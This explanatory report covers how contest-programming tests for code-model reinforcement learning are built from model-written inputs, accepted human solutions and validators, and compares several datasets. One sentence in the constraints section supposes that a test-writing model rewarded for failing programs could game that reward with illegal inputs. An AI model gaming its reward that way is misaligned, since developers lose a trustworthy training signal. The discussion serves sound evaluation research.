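# Building code tests from model-written inputs and the outputs of accepted human solutions

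## Why the model writes the question and a human program supplies the answer

In competitive programming, people write short programs to solve problems against the clock. Each problem statement describes a task, the format and maximum size of the input, a time limit of perhaps two seconds, and an example or two with answers. The contestant submits a program to the contest site's grading system, called an online judge, which runs it on hidden tests and returns a verdict. Developers of large language models now train their models on the same problems because a computer can grade the solutions.

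The training method is reinforcement learning. The policy, which is the model being trained, writes a batch of programs for a problem. Software runs each program on a set of tests, and an algorithm then adjusts the policy to make programs like the successful ones more likely.

A test consists of a test input, which is the data fed to the program, and an expected output, which is the stored answer that the software compares with what the program prints. The usual reward is all or nothing. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 to a program that passes every test and 0 to any other, while *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses +1 and −1. This follows the common contest rule that a program which fails on one input has not solved the problem. It also makes training fragile, because if even one test out of fifty stores a wrong answer, every correct program fails that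 test and the policy loses the reward for solving the problem.

So it matters a lot who writes the expected outputs. In a small made-up problem, the input is a list of at least two whole numbers, and the program must print the second-largest distinct value, or −1 if all the numbers are equal. For the list 7, 7, 3, 1, the right answer is 3.

Suppose a language model writes both the inputs and the answers for this problem's tests. It picks 7, 7, 3, 1, which is a good input because a careless program goes wrong on a repeated maximum. But the model overlooks the word "distinct", sorts the list, takes the second number and stores 7 as the expected output. Two programs from the policy are then graded. One handles repeats correctly, prints 3, fails the test and gets no reward. The other makes the same mistake as the test writer, prints 7 and gets the full reward. If the remaining tests contain no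 repeated maximum, both programs pass them, so the one wrong answer determines which program the training reinforces. Nobody watching the average reward would notice the error, because the reward rises as the policy learns the misreading.

The model that writes the tests is often different from the policy. He and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o for the tests and trained the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Using a separate model helps less if models trained on similar text tend to misread the same sentences. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) counts imprecise problem descriptions among the main weaknesses of programming benchmarks, because a model may read a vague description differently from the person who wrote the tests.

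Even a model that reads a hard problem correctly must solve it to work out the expected output. No model can process a list of 200,000 numbers just by reading it, so it would have to write a program, and a model that could reliably write that program would have little left to learn from the problem. Software testers call this the oracle problem: how to determine the correct output when there is no reference implementation to run. *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids it by keeping only problems that come with at least two programs already known to be correct.

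The model chooses the list 7, 7, 3, 1 as the input. A reference solution, a human-written program that a contest site accepted, runs on that list and prints 3, which becomes the expected output. The model's reading of the problem statement therefore doesn't directly affect the answer.

A misreading can still do milder damage. A model that misses the word "distinct" may not produce a list with a repeated maximum. If no test contains one, the program that sorts the list and takes the second element passes everything and earns the same reward as the correct program. An engineer might reasonably prefer this gap in the inputs to wrong expected outputs, because correct programs keep their reward and one more well-chosen input closes the gap.

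The coverage and legality of the test inputs therefore still depend on the model. If the problem statement forbids lists with only one number and the model produces one anyway, the reference solution may crash, or it may print something meaningless that then becomes the expected output. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with topological sorting, where the task is to list the nodes of a directed graph so that every arrow points forwards. A graph with a cycle has no such ordering, so there is no correct answer.

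Comparing outputs can also go wrong on this problem. A legal graph with n nodes may have as many as n! valid orderings (over 3.6 million for ten nodes), and the reference solution prints only one. An exact-match check would fail nearly every correct program, so the tests need a rule that accepts any valid ordering. In both *HARDTESTGEN* and *CodeContests+*, a language model writes that rule. If the model misreads the problem, the rule can be wrong even when the reference solution is flawless.

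### What contest organisers already do

Programming contest organizers adopted much the same arrangement long before language models could write code. Most tests are too large for a problem setter to type out. *Generators with testlib.h* (xuanquang1999, 2019) gives as typical examples an array of up to 200,000 elements and a tree with 100,000 vertices. The setter instead writes an input generator, a program that prints test inputs, and runs it several times with different parameters.

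A separate program, the input validator, checks whether each test input obeys the constraints in the problem statement. The contest site Codeforces requires a validator for every problem, and its guide to writing them uses the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, the main university competition, as an example of experienced setters making mistakes. If a problem allows several right answers, the setter adds a checker, which reads the input, the contestant's output and the jury's answer and decides whether to accept the output. The jury's answer comes from the setter's own solution.

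Setters commonly write these programs with testlib, a single-file C++ library. Mike Mirzayanov, the creator of Codeforces, says its first C++ versions date from 2005 and lists among its users the International Olympiad in Informatics, ICPC regional contests and every Codeforces round. In machine-learning research, Wang and colleagues have their model write generators with a simplified version of testlib, so that the model makes fewer errors in using it.

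Codeforces also lets contestants "hack" one another's programs by reading the code, looking for a flaw and submitting an input that should expose it. The jury's program, not the attacker, determines the right answer. As the Codeforces user qwexd explains, the judge compares the target's output with that of the jury's program, and after the hacking phase it runs all submissions again with the new tests included. A successful hack during an ordinary round earns 100 points. MikeMirzayanov later announced a further phase, "uphacking", in which contestants from the stronger division have a week after almost any contest to break solutions, and each successful input is automatically added to the problem's permanent tests. Rounds still include hacking after the contest. In one announced for March, awoo (2026) gave participants 12 hours to hack any solution.

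The closest human precedent for the method is a hack, in which a person looks for an input that breaks a solution and a trusted program supplies the output. Hacks have the same weaknesses. In the discussion under the uphacking announcement, one user asked how anyone could hack an author's solution when that solution determines the expected output. Another answered that the site assumes authors' solutions are correct, and that a system failure follows when they are not. Under awoo's announcement, a user complained that a hack had passed the validator even though its input broke the problem's constraints.

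### Why the official tests are out of reach

Contest sites already hold careful tests, but outsiders usually cannot get them. During a contest, secrecy is part of the challenge. IOI 2025's *Contest Rules*, for instance, bar any information about the actual test cases from the feedback to contestants. Many sites also keep their tests private afterwards. He et al. found that for most problems the human-written tests are proprietary and impossible to collect, although they did grade programs for the Japanese site AtCoder on official tests that had once been available.

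Codeforces shows tests on its results pages after a contest ends, but Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) note in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* that it does not show tests longer than about 400 characters in full. A collection of only the complete tests therefore lacks large inputs and lets slow programs pass, because a slow program finishes in time on a list of ten numbers but not on a list of 200,000.

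The sites do publish problem statements and accepted programs. Wang and colleagues roughly estimate that more than 100,000 problems have both a public statement and a public correct solution. In the dataset that He and colleagues gathered from 13 sites, 68% of the problems had at least one correct program.

He et al. send programs to Codeforces, a real online judge, to check how good their own tests are. They reject using its verdicts to reward the policy because training needs verdicts on hundreds of programs per problem, and getting them from the judge would take far too long.

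### How to score a set of tests

A set of tests sorts programs into those that pass and those that do not, and it can go wrong in two ways. Suppose the policy has written 20 programs for a problem and the online judge, which here stands for the truth, would accept 8 of them. The home-made tests give these results:

| | Pass every test | Fail at least one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 7 (true positives) | 1 (false negative) | 8 |
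| Wrong programs | 3 (false positives) | 9 (true negatives) | 12 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

A false positive is a wrong program that passes all the tests, and a false negative is a correct program that fails at least one. Three ratios follow from the table:

- The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of correct programs that pass: 7 / 8 = 87.5%.
- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong programs that fail: 9 / 12 = 75%.
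- Precision is the share of passing programs that are in fact correct: 7 / 10 = 70%.

Wang and colleagues use the two rates to diagnose different problems with the tests. A correct program should pass any test that has a legal input, the right expected output and a fair comparison, so a low TPR suggests that the tests themselves are faulty. A low TNR suggests that the tests are sound but too few of them cover the cases where programs fail.

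Precision is the share of rewards that go to correct programs, so of these measures it is the closest to what the policy receives in training. It also depends heavily on who wrote the programs. Suppose the same tests, with the same TPR and TNR, are used on a harder problem, where only 8 of the policy's 200 programs are correct. Seven of the correct programs pass, as before, but so do 48 of the 192 wrong ones (a quarter), and precision drops to 7 / 55, or about 13%. A precision figure therefore means little without some idea of how hard the problems were and how strong the programs' author was. TPR and TNR depend less on these factors, though they are not independent of them, since some wrong programs are easier to catch than others.

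Terminology varies across papers. Liu and colleagues use "false-positive" for a case where an illegal input makes a good program look faulty. In this report, that is a false negative.

### Where the method came from

The developers of AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 contest-programming system, faced a shortage of tests. Their dataset, CodeContests, began with the tests they could collect from Codeforces and older datasets. They then made new test inputs by mutation, making small random changes to existing inputs: adding to or subtracting from a number, swapping characters in a string, or flipping bits in binary data. They used no language model for this step. They ran 30 correct human programs on each mutated input and kept the input only if all 30 printed the same output, which became the expected output. This check also removed some illegal inputs, because programs tend to disagree or crash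 on them. It missed many others. By Wang and colleagues' count, about a third of the dataset's generated tests break the problem's constraints.

The process ran until it had 200 new tests for a problem or had used 10 hours of processor time. From the problems reserved for evaluation, the team also removed any with fewer than five hidden or generated tests. It also removed problems whose tests all had the same answer, because a program that printed that answer every time, such as "YES", would pass.

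To see how much this had helped, they took 50 problems that one of their smaller models had apparently solved and read one passing program for each. They did the same for two older collections: APPS, a large set of contest-style problems, and HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python functions.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Passing programs that were wrong or too slow |
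|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 20.99 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.77 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests before the additions | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

Later papers often quote these figures, sometimes inaccurately. The AlphaCode paper calls the third column a "false positive rate", but its denominator is the programs that passed, so it is 100% minus precision and can't be used to calculate a TNR. The last column includes wrong programs as well as slow ones. He et al. report that 46% of passing programs in CodeContests are correct but too inefficient, but subtracting the 4% that were wrong leaves 42%.

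The 4% is also easy to read too much into. It comes from 2 programs out of 50, and a standard 95% confidence interval for a count that small runs from about 0.5% to 14%. More importantly, an online judge rejects programs that exceed the time limit, and by that standard 46% of the programs that passed CodeContests' tests should have failed. Mutation makes small changes to existing inputs, so when those are short ones from a website, it will seldom produce the large, difficult inputs that make a slow program time out.

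AlphaCode included a model that wrote test inputs from the problem statement. At contest time, when no correct program was available, the system ran its candidate programs on these inputs and grouped the programs by their behavior. Its developers noted that even an invalid input can be useful for grouping, since nobody needs to know the right answer.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues used a language model to help create the tests. Their framework, EvalPlus, prompts ChatGPT with a HumanEval problem's reference solution and some existing inputs to get new inputs likely to cause trouble. Since querying ChatGPT thousands of times is slow and expensive, a mutation program then generates many more inputs from these, changing each value in a way that suits its type. Hand-written conditions filter out invalid inputs, and the reference solution supplies the expected outputs. EvalPlus increased the average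 number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1.

In one EvalPlus example, the task is to return the common elements of two lists, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements but then, in its last line, converted them to a set, which in Python does not preserve order. HumanEval's tests missed the bug because the order happened to come out right on their few short inputs. With the new tests, the measured success rates of the 26 models in the study fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. EvalPlus was built to measure models on small functions, though, and HumanEval has only 164 of them.

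Li, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *TACO*, applied this division of labour to roughly 26,000 contest problems, a scale fit for training. GPT-4 wrote the test inputs, and 30 verified human programs ran on each one. They kept an input and its output if the programs' outputs were consistent, and repeated the process to try to reach at least 200 tests per problem. By their own statistics, they met that target for the 1,000 problems in the test set, which average 202.3 tests, but the training problems average only 51.6.

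The target of 200 tests came from AlphaCode. The *TACO* paper cites the 60% for APPS, with about 20 tests, and then the 4%, with more than 200, as if the extra tests explained the drop. But the two figures come from different datasets, and the lower one also reflects the removal of badly tested problems. The AlphaCode paper had already cautioned that a high average number of tests does not make them exhaustive, because many may check similar cases. *TACO* also leaves out the 46%. This omission matters for its own method because GPT-4 typed the inputs out directly and, as Wang and colleagues object, a language model cannot type out a graph with a million vertices.

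## Writing inputs that expose wrong and slow programs

A language model can print a test input directly or write a program that generates inputs, as human problem setters do.

Printing works well for small inputs. For the second-largest-value problem, the model can test a repeated maximum by writing 4 on the first line and 7 7 3 1 on the second. Inputs like this run quickly and are easy for a person to check, but longer ones tend to contain mistakes. Many input formats begin with a count of the numbers that follow, so if the model writes a count of 500 and then prints 497 numbers, the input is invalid. A generator can avoid the miscount by building the list first and then printing its length.

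Size also limits which inputs a model can write out directly. A list of 200,000 numbers of up to a billion takes about two million characters, which would fill or overflow most models' context windows (the amount of text they can handle at once). A generator for the same list takes about five lines of Python. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) includes a prompt that lets the model print short inputs directly but requires it to write a C++ generator for lists of around 100,000 elements. The model must also supply a set of seeds, the numbers that start the generator's random choices, and each seed must produce a different legal input.

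An engineer who keeps a generator and its seeds can also recreate the same inputs later, or get more by adding seeds. But one mistake in a generator can spoil every input it prints.

### The four kinds of input in HardTestGen

He and colleagues use both routes in HardTestGen. GPT-4o receives the problem statement, a reference solution and an input validator that it wrote in an earlier step, because they found that seeing these makes it more likely to produce legal inputs. The method has four kinds of input, though any one problem gets at most three of them:

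| Kind | What the model writes | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (LLMGen) | The inputs themselves | 10 |
| Range-based (RPGen) | One function that returns random legal inputs | 20 |
| Stratified (SPGen) | One function for each category of answer | 10 per category |
| Hacking (HackGen) | One function for each way a flawed program might fail | 10 per function |

The direct inputs imitate the examples in the problem statement. They must not exceed 300 characters, and the model skips them if no legal input is that short.

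The range-based function picks random data of the right type and size. This is hard when random data almost never meets the constraints. In one problem that He and colleagues use as an example in the prompt, the input is a set of up to 100,000 sticks that cannot form a polygon, so the longest stick must be at least as long as all the others put together. Thousands of random lengths almost never meet this condition, and a function that kept drawing until they did might run forever. The prompt forbids such loops. The example instead picks the longest stick first, then picks a total for the other sticks that is no larger, splits that total at random and shuffles the result.

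Random inputs have a different weakness on problems with only a few possible answers, because nearly all of the inputs may have the same answer. Suppose the input is two grids of zeros and ones, and a move picks a rectangle in the first grid and flips its four corner cells. The program must decide whether moves can turn the first grid into the second. Each move flips either zero or two cells in every row and column, so the answer is "Yes" only if the grids differ in an even number of cells in every row and column. For two random 10-by-10 grids, the chance of that is 1 in 524,288. Twenty random tests would almost certainly all have the answer "No", and a program that always printed "No" would pass them.

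For problems like this, the model lists the categories of answer and writes a stratified generator for each. To get a "Yes", the function makes a random first grid, applies some random moves and prints the result as the second grid. To get a "No", it does the same but flips one more cell before printing the second grid.

The stratified generators, one for each category, replace the range-based one. Keeping the range-based generator as well would mostly add inputs from whichever category random data usually falls into. A yes/no problem gets 20 generated inputs with either approach, but the stratified generators aim for ten with each answer. If an input lands in the wrong category, the test is still sound because the reference solution computes the answer.

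Illegal inputs are a bigger problem. He and colleagues show the generators for a Codeforces problem in which the program must turn a number n into m by multiplying by 2 and 3, or print −1 if that is impossible. Neither number may exceed 500 million. The generator for the possible cases multiplies up to 20 times and stops once the result passes 500 million, but it then outputs that oversized result as m. By a rough calculation, this happens in almost nine runs out of ten, so a validator that enforces the limit would leave only one or two of the ten inputs on average, and sometimes none.

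The hacking inputs target programs that are wrong or slow only in unusual cases. The model describes several flawed programs that a contestant might write, works out when each would fail, and writes a generator for each case. Sometimes the generator only has to print one value. For example, if the problem asks whether a number is the sum of two positive even numbers, a careless program that prints "Yes" for every even number is wrong for 2.

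Inputs that expose slow programs can take more thought to write. Suppose the task is to keep deleting pairs of identical neighbouring letters from a string of up to 100,000 letters until none are left, and a slow program scans the whole string repeatedly, deleting every pair it meets. A string of doubled letters such as aabbcc is a poor test despite its many pairs, because the program deletes them all in one scan. In a mirrored string such as abccba, each scan can remove only the middle pair. At full length, the program needs 50,000 scans and reads about 2.5 billion letters.

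A generator written to catch one mistake may also catch another. For the multiplication problem, GPT-4o wrote a hacking generator that makes n at most 5 and m at least 400 million, to slow down programs that try every sequence of multiplications. A different faulty program prints −1 if n does not divide m, and otherwise counts the factors of 2 and 3 in m / n without checking for other factors. For n = 5 and m = 25 it prints 0, although the right answer is −1. This program passes all ten of the published direct inputs and everything the stratified generators can produce, because none of those inputs leaves another factor in m / n. Ten runs of the hacking generator would almost certainly catch it, since such a small n often divides m.

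The GPT-4o calls cost an average of $0.23 per problem, including a custom function for comparing outputs where the problem needs one. At that rate, the 26,600 problems in the finished dataset cost about $6,100, excluding the computing time for running the reference solutions.

### Two programs that are correct but too slow

He and colleagues discuss two AtCoder problems for which a Qwen model wrote a correct program that was too slow to pass the official tests. They label the first ABC117C, but their description appears to match ABC177C. Given a list of N whole numbers, with N up to 200,000, the program must add up the products of all pairs. It prints the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,000,000,007, which keeps the result small. For the list 1, 2, 3, the sum is 1×2 + 1×3 + 2×3 = 11.

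A fast program takes one pass through the list. It squares the total, subtracts the sum of the squares and halves the result, which here gives (36 − 14) / 2 = 11. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B instead wrote two nested loops that multiply every pair, which takes N(N − 1)/2 multiplications.

A direct input of 300 characters holds fewer than 150 numbers, so the slow program does at most about 11,000 multiplications and finishes almost instantly. It also passed the *TACO* tests, which are small too. At N = 200,000 it needs about 20 billion multiplications. Even at a billion a second, they would take about 20 seconds, ten times a two-second limit.

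The range-based generator for this problem picks N at random between 2 and 200,000 and fills the list with random values. At a billion multiplications a second, the program exceeds two seconds once N passes about 63,000. Roughly two runs in three would therefore expose it, and the chance that all 20 runs miss it is negligible. The values don't affect the running time, because the nested loops do the same amount of work on any N numbers.

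In the second problem, ABC139C, the input values matter a lot. The input gives the heights of up to 100,000 squares in a row. A player may start on any square and keeps moving right as long as the next square is no higher. The program must print the largest possible number of moves. For heights 5, 9, 7, 7, 8, the answer is 2, moving from the 9 to the second 7.

One pass through the row is enough, using a counter that resets to zero whenever the height rises. The program from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B instead tries every starting square and scans right from each one until the height rises. In the worst case this takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, as in the first problem.

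With random heights, however, the walks are very short. The program always makes the first comparison. It makes the second only if the first step did not go up (probability 1/2), and the third only if the first three heights are in falling order (probability 1/6). The average number of comparisons per starting square is 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + … = e − 1, or about 1.72. Even the largest random input needs only about 172,000 comparisons, and the slow program passed all the range-based tests.

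GPT-4o wrote three hacking generators for this problem, each of which prints 100,000 heights. The slow program's work on each follows from its code:

| Heights | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Random | about 172,000 |
| Steadily rising | 99,999 |
| Alternating between 1 billion and 1 | about 150,000 |
| Steadily falling | 4,999,950,000 |

With falling heights, every walk continues to the end of the row, and this input made the program time out. The other two hacking inputs are even easier for it than random heights. Only one of the model's three guesses worked, but one failed test is enough to reject a program. None of the three generators makes random choices, so running each ten times produces ten copies of the same input.

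Large random inputs also miss a simpler mistake in ABC139C. A program that wrongly stops when the next square has the same height can give a wrong answer only if two neighbouring heights are equal. The random heights range up to a billion, so the chance of such a tie across all 20 inputs is about one in a thousand. The three hacking generators never produce ties. Short direct inputs with small heights can easily contain them, so they are worth keeping even though they rarely expose a slow program.

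### One generator and about 20 commands

For *CodeContests+*, Wang and colleagues have the model write a single generator for each problem and control it through commands. Their generator agent, a language model that can revise its work in response to error messages, first lists the constraints in the problem statement, then identifies mistakes contestants might make and corner cases that would reveal them. Based on this analysis, it uses testlib to write a C++ generator, along with about 20 commands for running it.

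Each command sets parameters such as input size and data pattern, and together the commands are supposed to cover inputs from tiny to the largest. HardTestGen's functions take no parameters, so the input size is often random.

One published example is a generator for a Codeforces problem about a garden, a grid of up to 200 squares with 1 to 1,000 flowers on each. Up to seven squares are marked as important. The program must choose squares to concrete over so that all the important ones are covered and connected, while destroying as few flowers as possible. The generator's parameters are the numbers of rows, columns and important squares, and a type. The type "allmin" puts one flower on every square and "allmax" puts 1,000, while "corners", "line" and "block" set where the important squares go. One command makes a garden with a single square, and another makes a narrow one of 100 by 2.

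The commands are less varied than their names make them seem, because the code for "line" and "block" places the important squares the same way, one after another from the top left. In all eight commands that use these types, the important squares are already connected, so the right answer is to cover only them. A program that is bad at connecting distant squares would pass all eight tests, and only the remaining commands could catch it.

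The agent cannot choose its own random seeds. The generator calculates the seed from a hash of the command's text, so the same command always gives the same input. Wang and colleagues also require the agent to use testlib's random functions instead of those in the C++ standard library, so that the results are the same on every platform.

To get a new input of the same type, a user adds a label to the end of the command. The generator ignores the label, but the label changes the hash and therefore the seed. Running each command once gives an average of 25 tests per problem, and running each one five times with different seeds gives 98. The total is less than 125, presumably because some commands use no randomness. Wang and colleagues suggest using fewer tests in training, where running them is slow, and more when evaluating a finished model.

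They expect the agent's first attempt to contain mistakes. If the generator does not compile, takes too long or prints an input that the validator rejects, the agent receives the error message and revises the program and its commands. HardTestGen discards illegal inputs. Revision needs more calls to the model, but it can save a whole category of tests. In the multiplication problem, an agent told that m was over the limit could make the generator stop one multiplication earlier.

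### Changes in newer systems

*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also generates every possible small input. In the problem about heights, for example, only 363 rows have one to five squares with heights from 1 to 3, and they include a tie in every position. This strategy is most practical when one input can hold many separate cases, as is common on Codeforces.

Their other two strategies are closer to HardTestGen's. One makes large random inputs and extreme ones, such as values that overflow an integer type or cases where a common greedy algorithm fails. The other builds inputs that make slow algorithms exceed the time limit. The system then removes illegal inputs and duplicates, and picks the final tests from a balanced mix of sizes, structures and difficulty levels.

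Zhou and colleagues measured how much each strategy contributes by removing one at a time and grading 33 model-written programs on each of 720 recent Codeforces problems. With all three strategies, 1.3% of the wrong programs passed. The share rose to 1.7% without the exhaustive small inputs, 1.6% without the random and extreme ones, and 1.4% without the inputs aimed at the time limit. These differences are small, and the last is within the margin of error, 0.2 percentage points. The strategies probably overlap a lot, because large random inputs already catch slow programs like the one that multiplies every pair. Averaging over hundreds of problems can therefore make the time-limit inputs look almost unnecessary, even though a problem like ABC139C needs them.

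A few systems improve generators after the model has written them. In *CodeContests-O* (2026), the model writes new commands for an existing generator and can edit its code if an option is missing or broken. This gives it a chance to fix errors like the identical "line" and "block" types. *ShadowProbe* (2026), which looks for security weaknesses in ordinary software, has the model write several generators that take the input size as a parameter. The tool runs the target code on inputs of different sizes and keeps the generator whose inputs make the running time grow fastest. On the slow program for ABC139C, this kind of measurement would pick out the falling heights without anyone working out the comparisons.

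Measuring running time in this way requires a particular program to attack. *CodeHacker* (2026) also searches for inputs that break one given submission, and *Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this as part of a system that solves contest problems. Solvita gets its expected outputs from a model-written solver, so they aren't backed by an accepted human solution, but the same search for inputs could be used with one.

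One of its agents writes a testlib generator and repairs it when it fails. Another examines the program under test, guesses what kind of bug it might have and chooses between corner cases, inputs of the maximum size and hash collisions. Hash collisions target programs that compare long strings by calculating a short number, or hash, from each. Such a program treats two different strings with the same hash as equal, but random strings very rarely collide, so the agent has to construct them mathematically. If the first type of attack fails, the agent tries another. The system also records which attacks worked on which kinds of problem and uses this to improve later choices. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks still give poor coverage of bugs that depend heavily on mathematics, such as mistakes in number theory or in the rounding tolerance of a geometry problem.

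## Checking that inputs obey the problem's constraints

An input that violates the problem's constraints can make a correct program fail and lose its reward, because programmers are entitled to rely on those constraints. A legal but useless input only wastes running time. If a generator prints the same list ten times, nine of the runs add nothing, but every correct program still passes.

Suppose the second-largest-value problem allows at most 200,000 numbers. A correct C++ program may reserve space for exactly 200,000 and read the list into it. If a generator prints 250,000 numbers, this program writes past the end of its memory and may crash. A reference solution that uses a growing list handles the extra numbers and prints an answer, which becomes the expected output. The stored test looks fine, but a correct program can fail it. Many problem statements also allow thousands of small cases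 in one input but cap their total size, and an input that exceeds the cap can make a correct program time out.

Illegal inputs can also make a set of tests look strict. A single input that crashes every program gives a TNR of 100% and a TPR of zero, since wrong and correct programs all fail. If a developer rewards a test-writing model for making programs fail, the model can easily earn the reward by writing illegal inputs.

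Wang and colleagues say that illegal inputs cause false positives as well as false negatives. With an all-or-nothing reward, adding a test never turns a failing program into a passing one, so an illegal input can cause a false positive only by taking the place of a legal input that the wrong program would have failed.

### A third of the generated tests in CodeContests

Wang and colleagues ran their own validators on all 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, the AlphaCode dataset, and 0.79 million (67.1%) passed. The other roughly 390,000 tests, around 30 per problem on average, had illegal inputs. These inputs had all passed AlphaCode's check that 30 correct programs print the same output, so agreement between solutions does not reliably show that an input is legal.

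One weakness of the count is that a language model wrote the validators. A validator that is too strict would overstate the share of illegal inputs, and one with a missing check would understate it. Wang and colleagues don't report checking a sample of the verdicts by hand.

Wang and colleagues found that on more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems, the CodeContests tests passed at most 10% of the correct submissions and failed at least 90% of the wrong ones. A policy training on such a problem would almost never receive a reward, even for correct programs. They give two main causes, illegal inputs and the lack of custom checkers for problems with several right answers, but don't say how many problems each accounts for. Zhou and colleagues also find that existing datasets reject correct programs at a higher rate than they accept wrong ones. They say invalid inputs are often the cause, but don't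 give a breakdown either.

### What a validator checks

A validator can only check stated constraints, so it has little to check when a problem statement gives no limits on the data. Wang and colleagues removed such problems from their dataset as low-quality.

The most basic check is that the input is formatted correctly, with the right number of values in the right places and the right spaces and line breaks. This matters because a formatting error that is harmless in one programming language can crash a program in another. The usual C++ way of reading a number skips blank lines, but a Python program that reads one line and converts it to a number crashes if the line is empty.

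The next checks cover the ranges of individual values, and then the relations between values. The problem statement may require that one number be no larger than another, or that the sizes of all the cases add up to at most 200,000. An input can violate such a constraint even if each value is within its own range.

Structural promises, such as "the graph has no cycle", concern the input as a whole. A validator can check for cycles by repeatedly deleting a node that has no incoming arrows, along with its outgoing arrows. If it deletes every node, the graph has no cycle. If nodes remain but none can be deleted, each has an incoming arrow, so following the arrows backwards must eventually lead to a node already visited, which means there is a cycle.

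Wang and colleagues publish a complete validator for a problem called *Color the Map Extreme*. Each map has up to 35 countries, drawn as polygons with 3 to 50 corners. The program must print the smallest number of colours that gives different colours to any two countries sharing a stretch of border. The validator uses testlib to read each corner like this (comments added):

```cpp
long long x = inf.readLong(-1000, 1000);  // whole number in range
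inf.readSpace();                          // exactly one space
long long y = inf.readLong(-1000, 1000);  // same range again
inf.readEoln();                           // end of line
```

These four lines check both format and range. The validator stops with an error if the input has two spaces between the numbers or if x is 1001.

The statement also requires every polygon to have a positive area and its corners to be listed counter-clockwise. The validator checks both with one formula, which adds up x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ for each pair of neighbouring corners, including the last and the first. The total is twice the area if the corners run counter-clockwise, and minus twice the area if they run clockwise. For the corners (0,0), (4,0), (0,3), the total is 12, so the validator accepts the triangle. If the same corners are listed in reverse, the total is −12, so the validator rejects it.

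The remaining constraints are that a polygon's edges may meet only at its corners and that no two countries may overlap. The validator checks every pair of edges for crossings and checks whether any corner of one country lies inside another.

The code still accepts several kinds of illegal input. The statement allows at most 35 maps in one input, but the code never counts them. It also checks only for edges that properly cross, so it accepts a polygon that touches itself. One example is (0,0), (4,0), (4,4), (2,0), (0,4), whose fourth corner lies on its first edge.

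More seriously, it accepts a map in which the same country appears twice. The two copies overlap completely, but every corner of one lies on the border of the other, not inside it, and no edges cross.

A map that illegally includes the same country twice can make two correct programs give different answers. Corners are listed counter-clockwise, so each country lies to the left of its border, and two legal neighbours follow their shared border in opposite directions. A program may therefore look only for overlapping edges that run in opposite directions. It finds none between a country and its duplicate, so it prints 1, while a program that ignores direction prints 2. Both programs are correct on every legal map, but the one whose output differs from the reference solution's fails the test.

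### How the systems check their validators

In *CodeContests+*, a validator agent reads the problem statement, lists the constraints and writes a program to check inputs against them. Wang and colleagues then run this validator on the sample inputs from the statement, which are legal by definition. If the validator rejects a sample, the agent receives the sample and the error message and revises the code. The agent also tries again if the program fails to compile, crashes or takes too long.

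Testing a validator on the sample inputs can reveal that it wrongly rejects ordinary inputs, but not that it lacks a check, because a validator that accepted everything would accept all the samples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. They sort the common errors into constraints that the agent understood but coded wrongly and constraints that it overlooked, and they have no automatic remedy for the overlooked ones. Some coding errors also go undetected. The polygon validator's comments correctly state the rule against overlapping countries, but its code accepts some inputs that break it, and no legal sample can reveal that.

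Testing a validator on the sample inputs also misses some wrong rejections, because samples are usually small. Suppose a validator requires fewer than 200,000 numbers where the statement allows up to 200,000. The samples pass, but the validator rejects every input of the maximum size. The generator agent receives an error message about a legal input and may respond by making its inputs smaller. That would do little harm here, but if an agent mistakenly wrote the limit as 20,000, the tests might no longer catch slow programs.

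Wang and colleagues list 100% of the *CodeContests+* tests as correct, against 67.1% for CodeContests. They kept only inputs that their validators accepted, so the 100% follows from how they built the dataset and is not an independent measurement. They released the validators with the generators, so anyone can run the same checks on new inputs or look for mistakes in the checks.

AutoCode tests validators on illegal inputs too. Zhou and colleagues have a model write 40 labeled inputs for each problem. Ten are legal, and 30 are illegal but would become legal with a small change. The model also writes three validators. The system runs all three on the 40 inputs and keeps the one whose verdicts match the labels most often.

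The paper's example is a problem that gives three numbers, X, Y and K. The program must place two perpendicular line segments, each at least K long, with endpoints at whole-number coordinates in a box X wide and Y high. The problem statement guarantees that this is always possible. The input 4 4 5 is legal because the diagonals of the box are perpendicular and each is about 5.66 long. The input 4 4 6 is illegal because not even one segment of length 6 fits. Each number is within its allowed range, so a validator that checks only ranges accepts the input and loses a point.

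Nearly legal inputs reveal only the validator mistakes that they trigger. For example, a validator that compares K with the diagonal of the box would get both of these examples right but wrongly accept 4 3 5. One segment of length 5 fits in that box from corner to corner, but a perpendicular segment of the same length does not. K may be at most √2 times the shorter side, which is about 4.24 here.

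The labels also come from a model. If it misses a constraint both when writing the inputs and when writing the validators, a validator without that check can get a perfect score. There is also no minimum score, so AutoCode keeps the best of the three validators even if all of them do badly. Still, this is the only safeguard in the three systems that tests whether a validator rejects invalid inputs.

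HardTestGen relies more on instructions. He et al. ask GPT-4o for a Python function that returns true or false, and tell it that anything after "It's guaranteed that" needs checking. They also give it a reference solution so that it can work out facts that make checking easier.

One of their published validators uses such a fact. In Codeforces 1096A, each case gives a range from l to r, and the program must find two different numbers in the range, one of which divides the other. The problem statement guarantees that such a pair exists. The smallest number in the range is l, and its next multiple is 2l, so a pair exists exactly when 2l is no greater than r. The validator checks this with a single comparison instead of searching for a pair, and it also checks the format and the ranges.

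The model may skip a constraint if checking it would take too long or make the code too complicated. Under the prompt's guidelines, one pass over a million values, or a comparison of all pairs among a thousand, is reasonable. The prompt's example of a constraint to skip comes from a problem in which the program must recover a hidden permutation of the numbers from 1 to n. For each position, the input gives the sum of the earlier numbers that are smaller than the one at that position. For the permutation 2, 1, 3, the input is 0, 0, 3.

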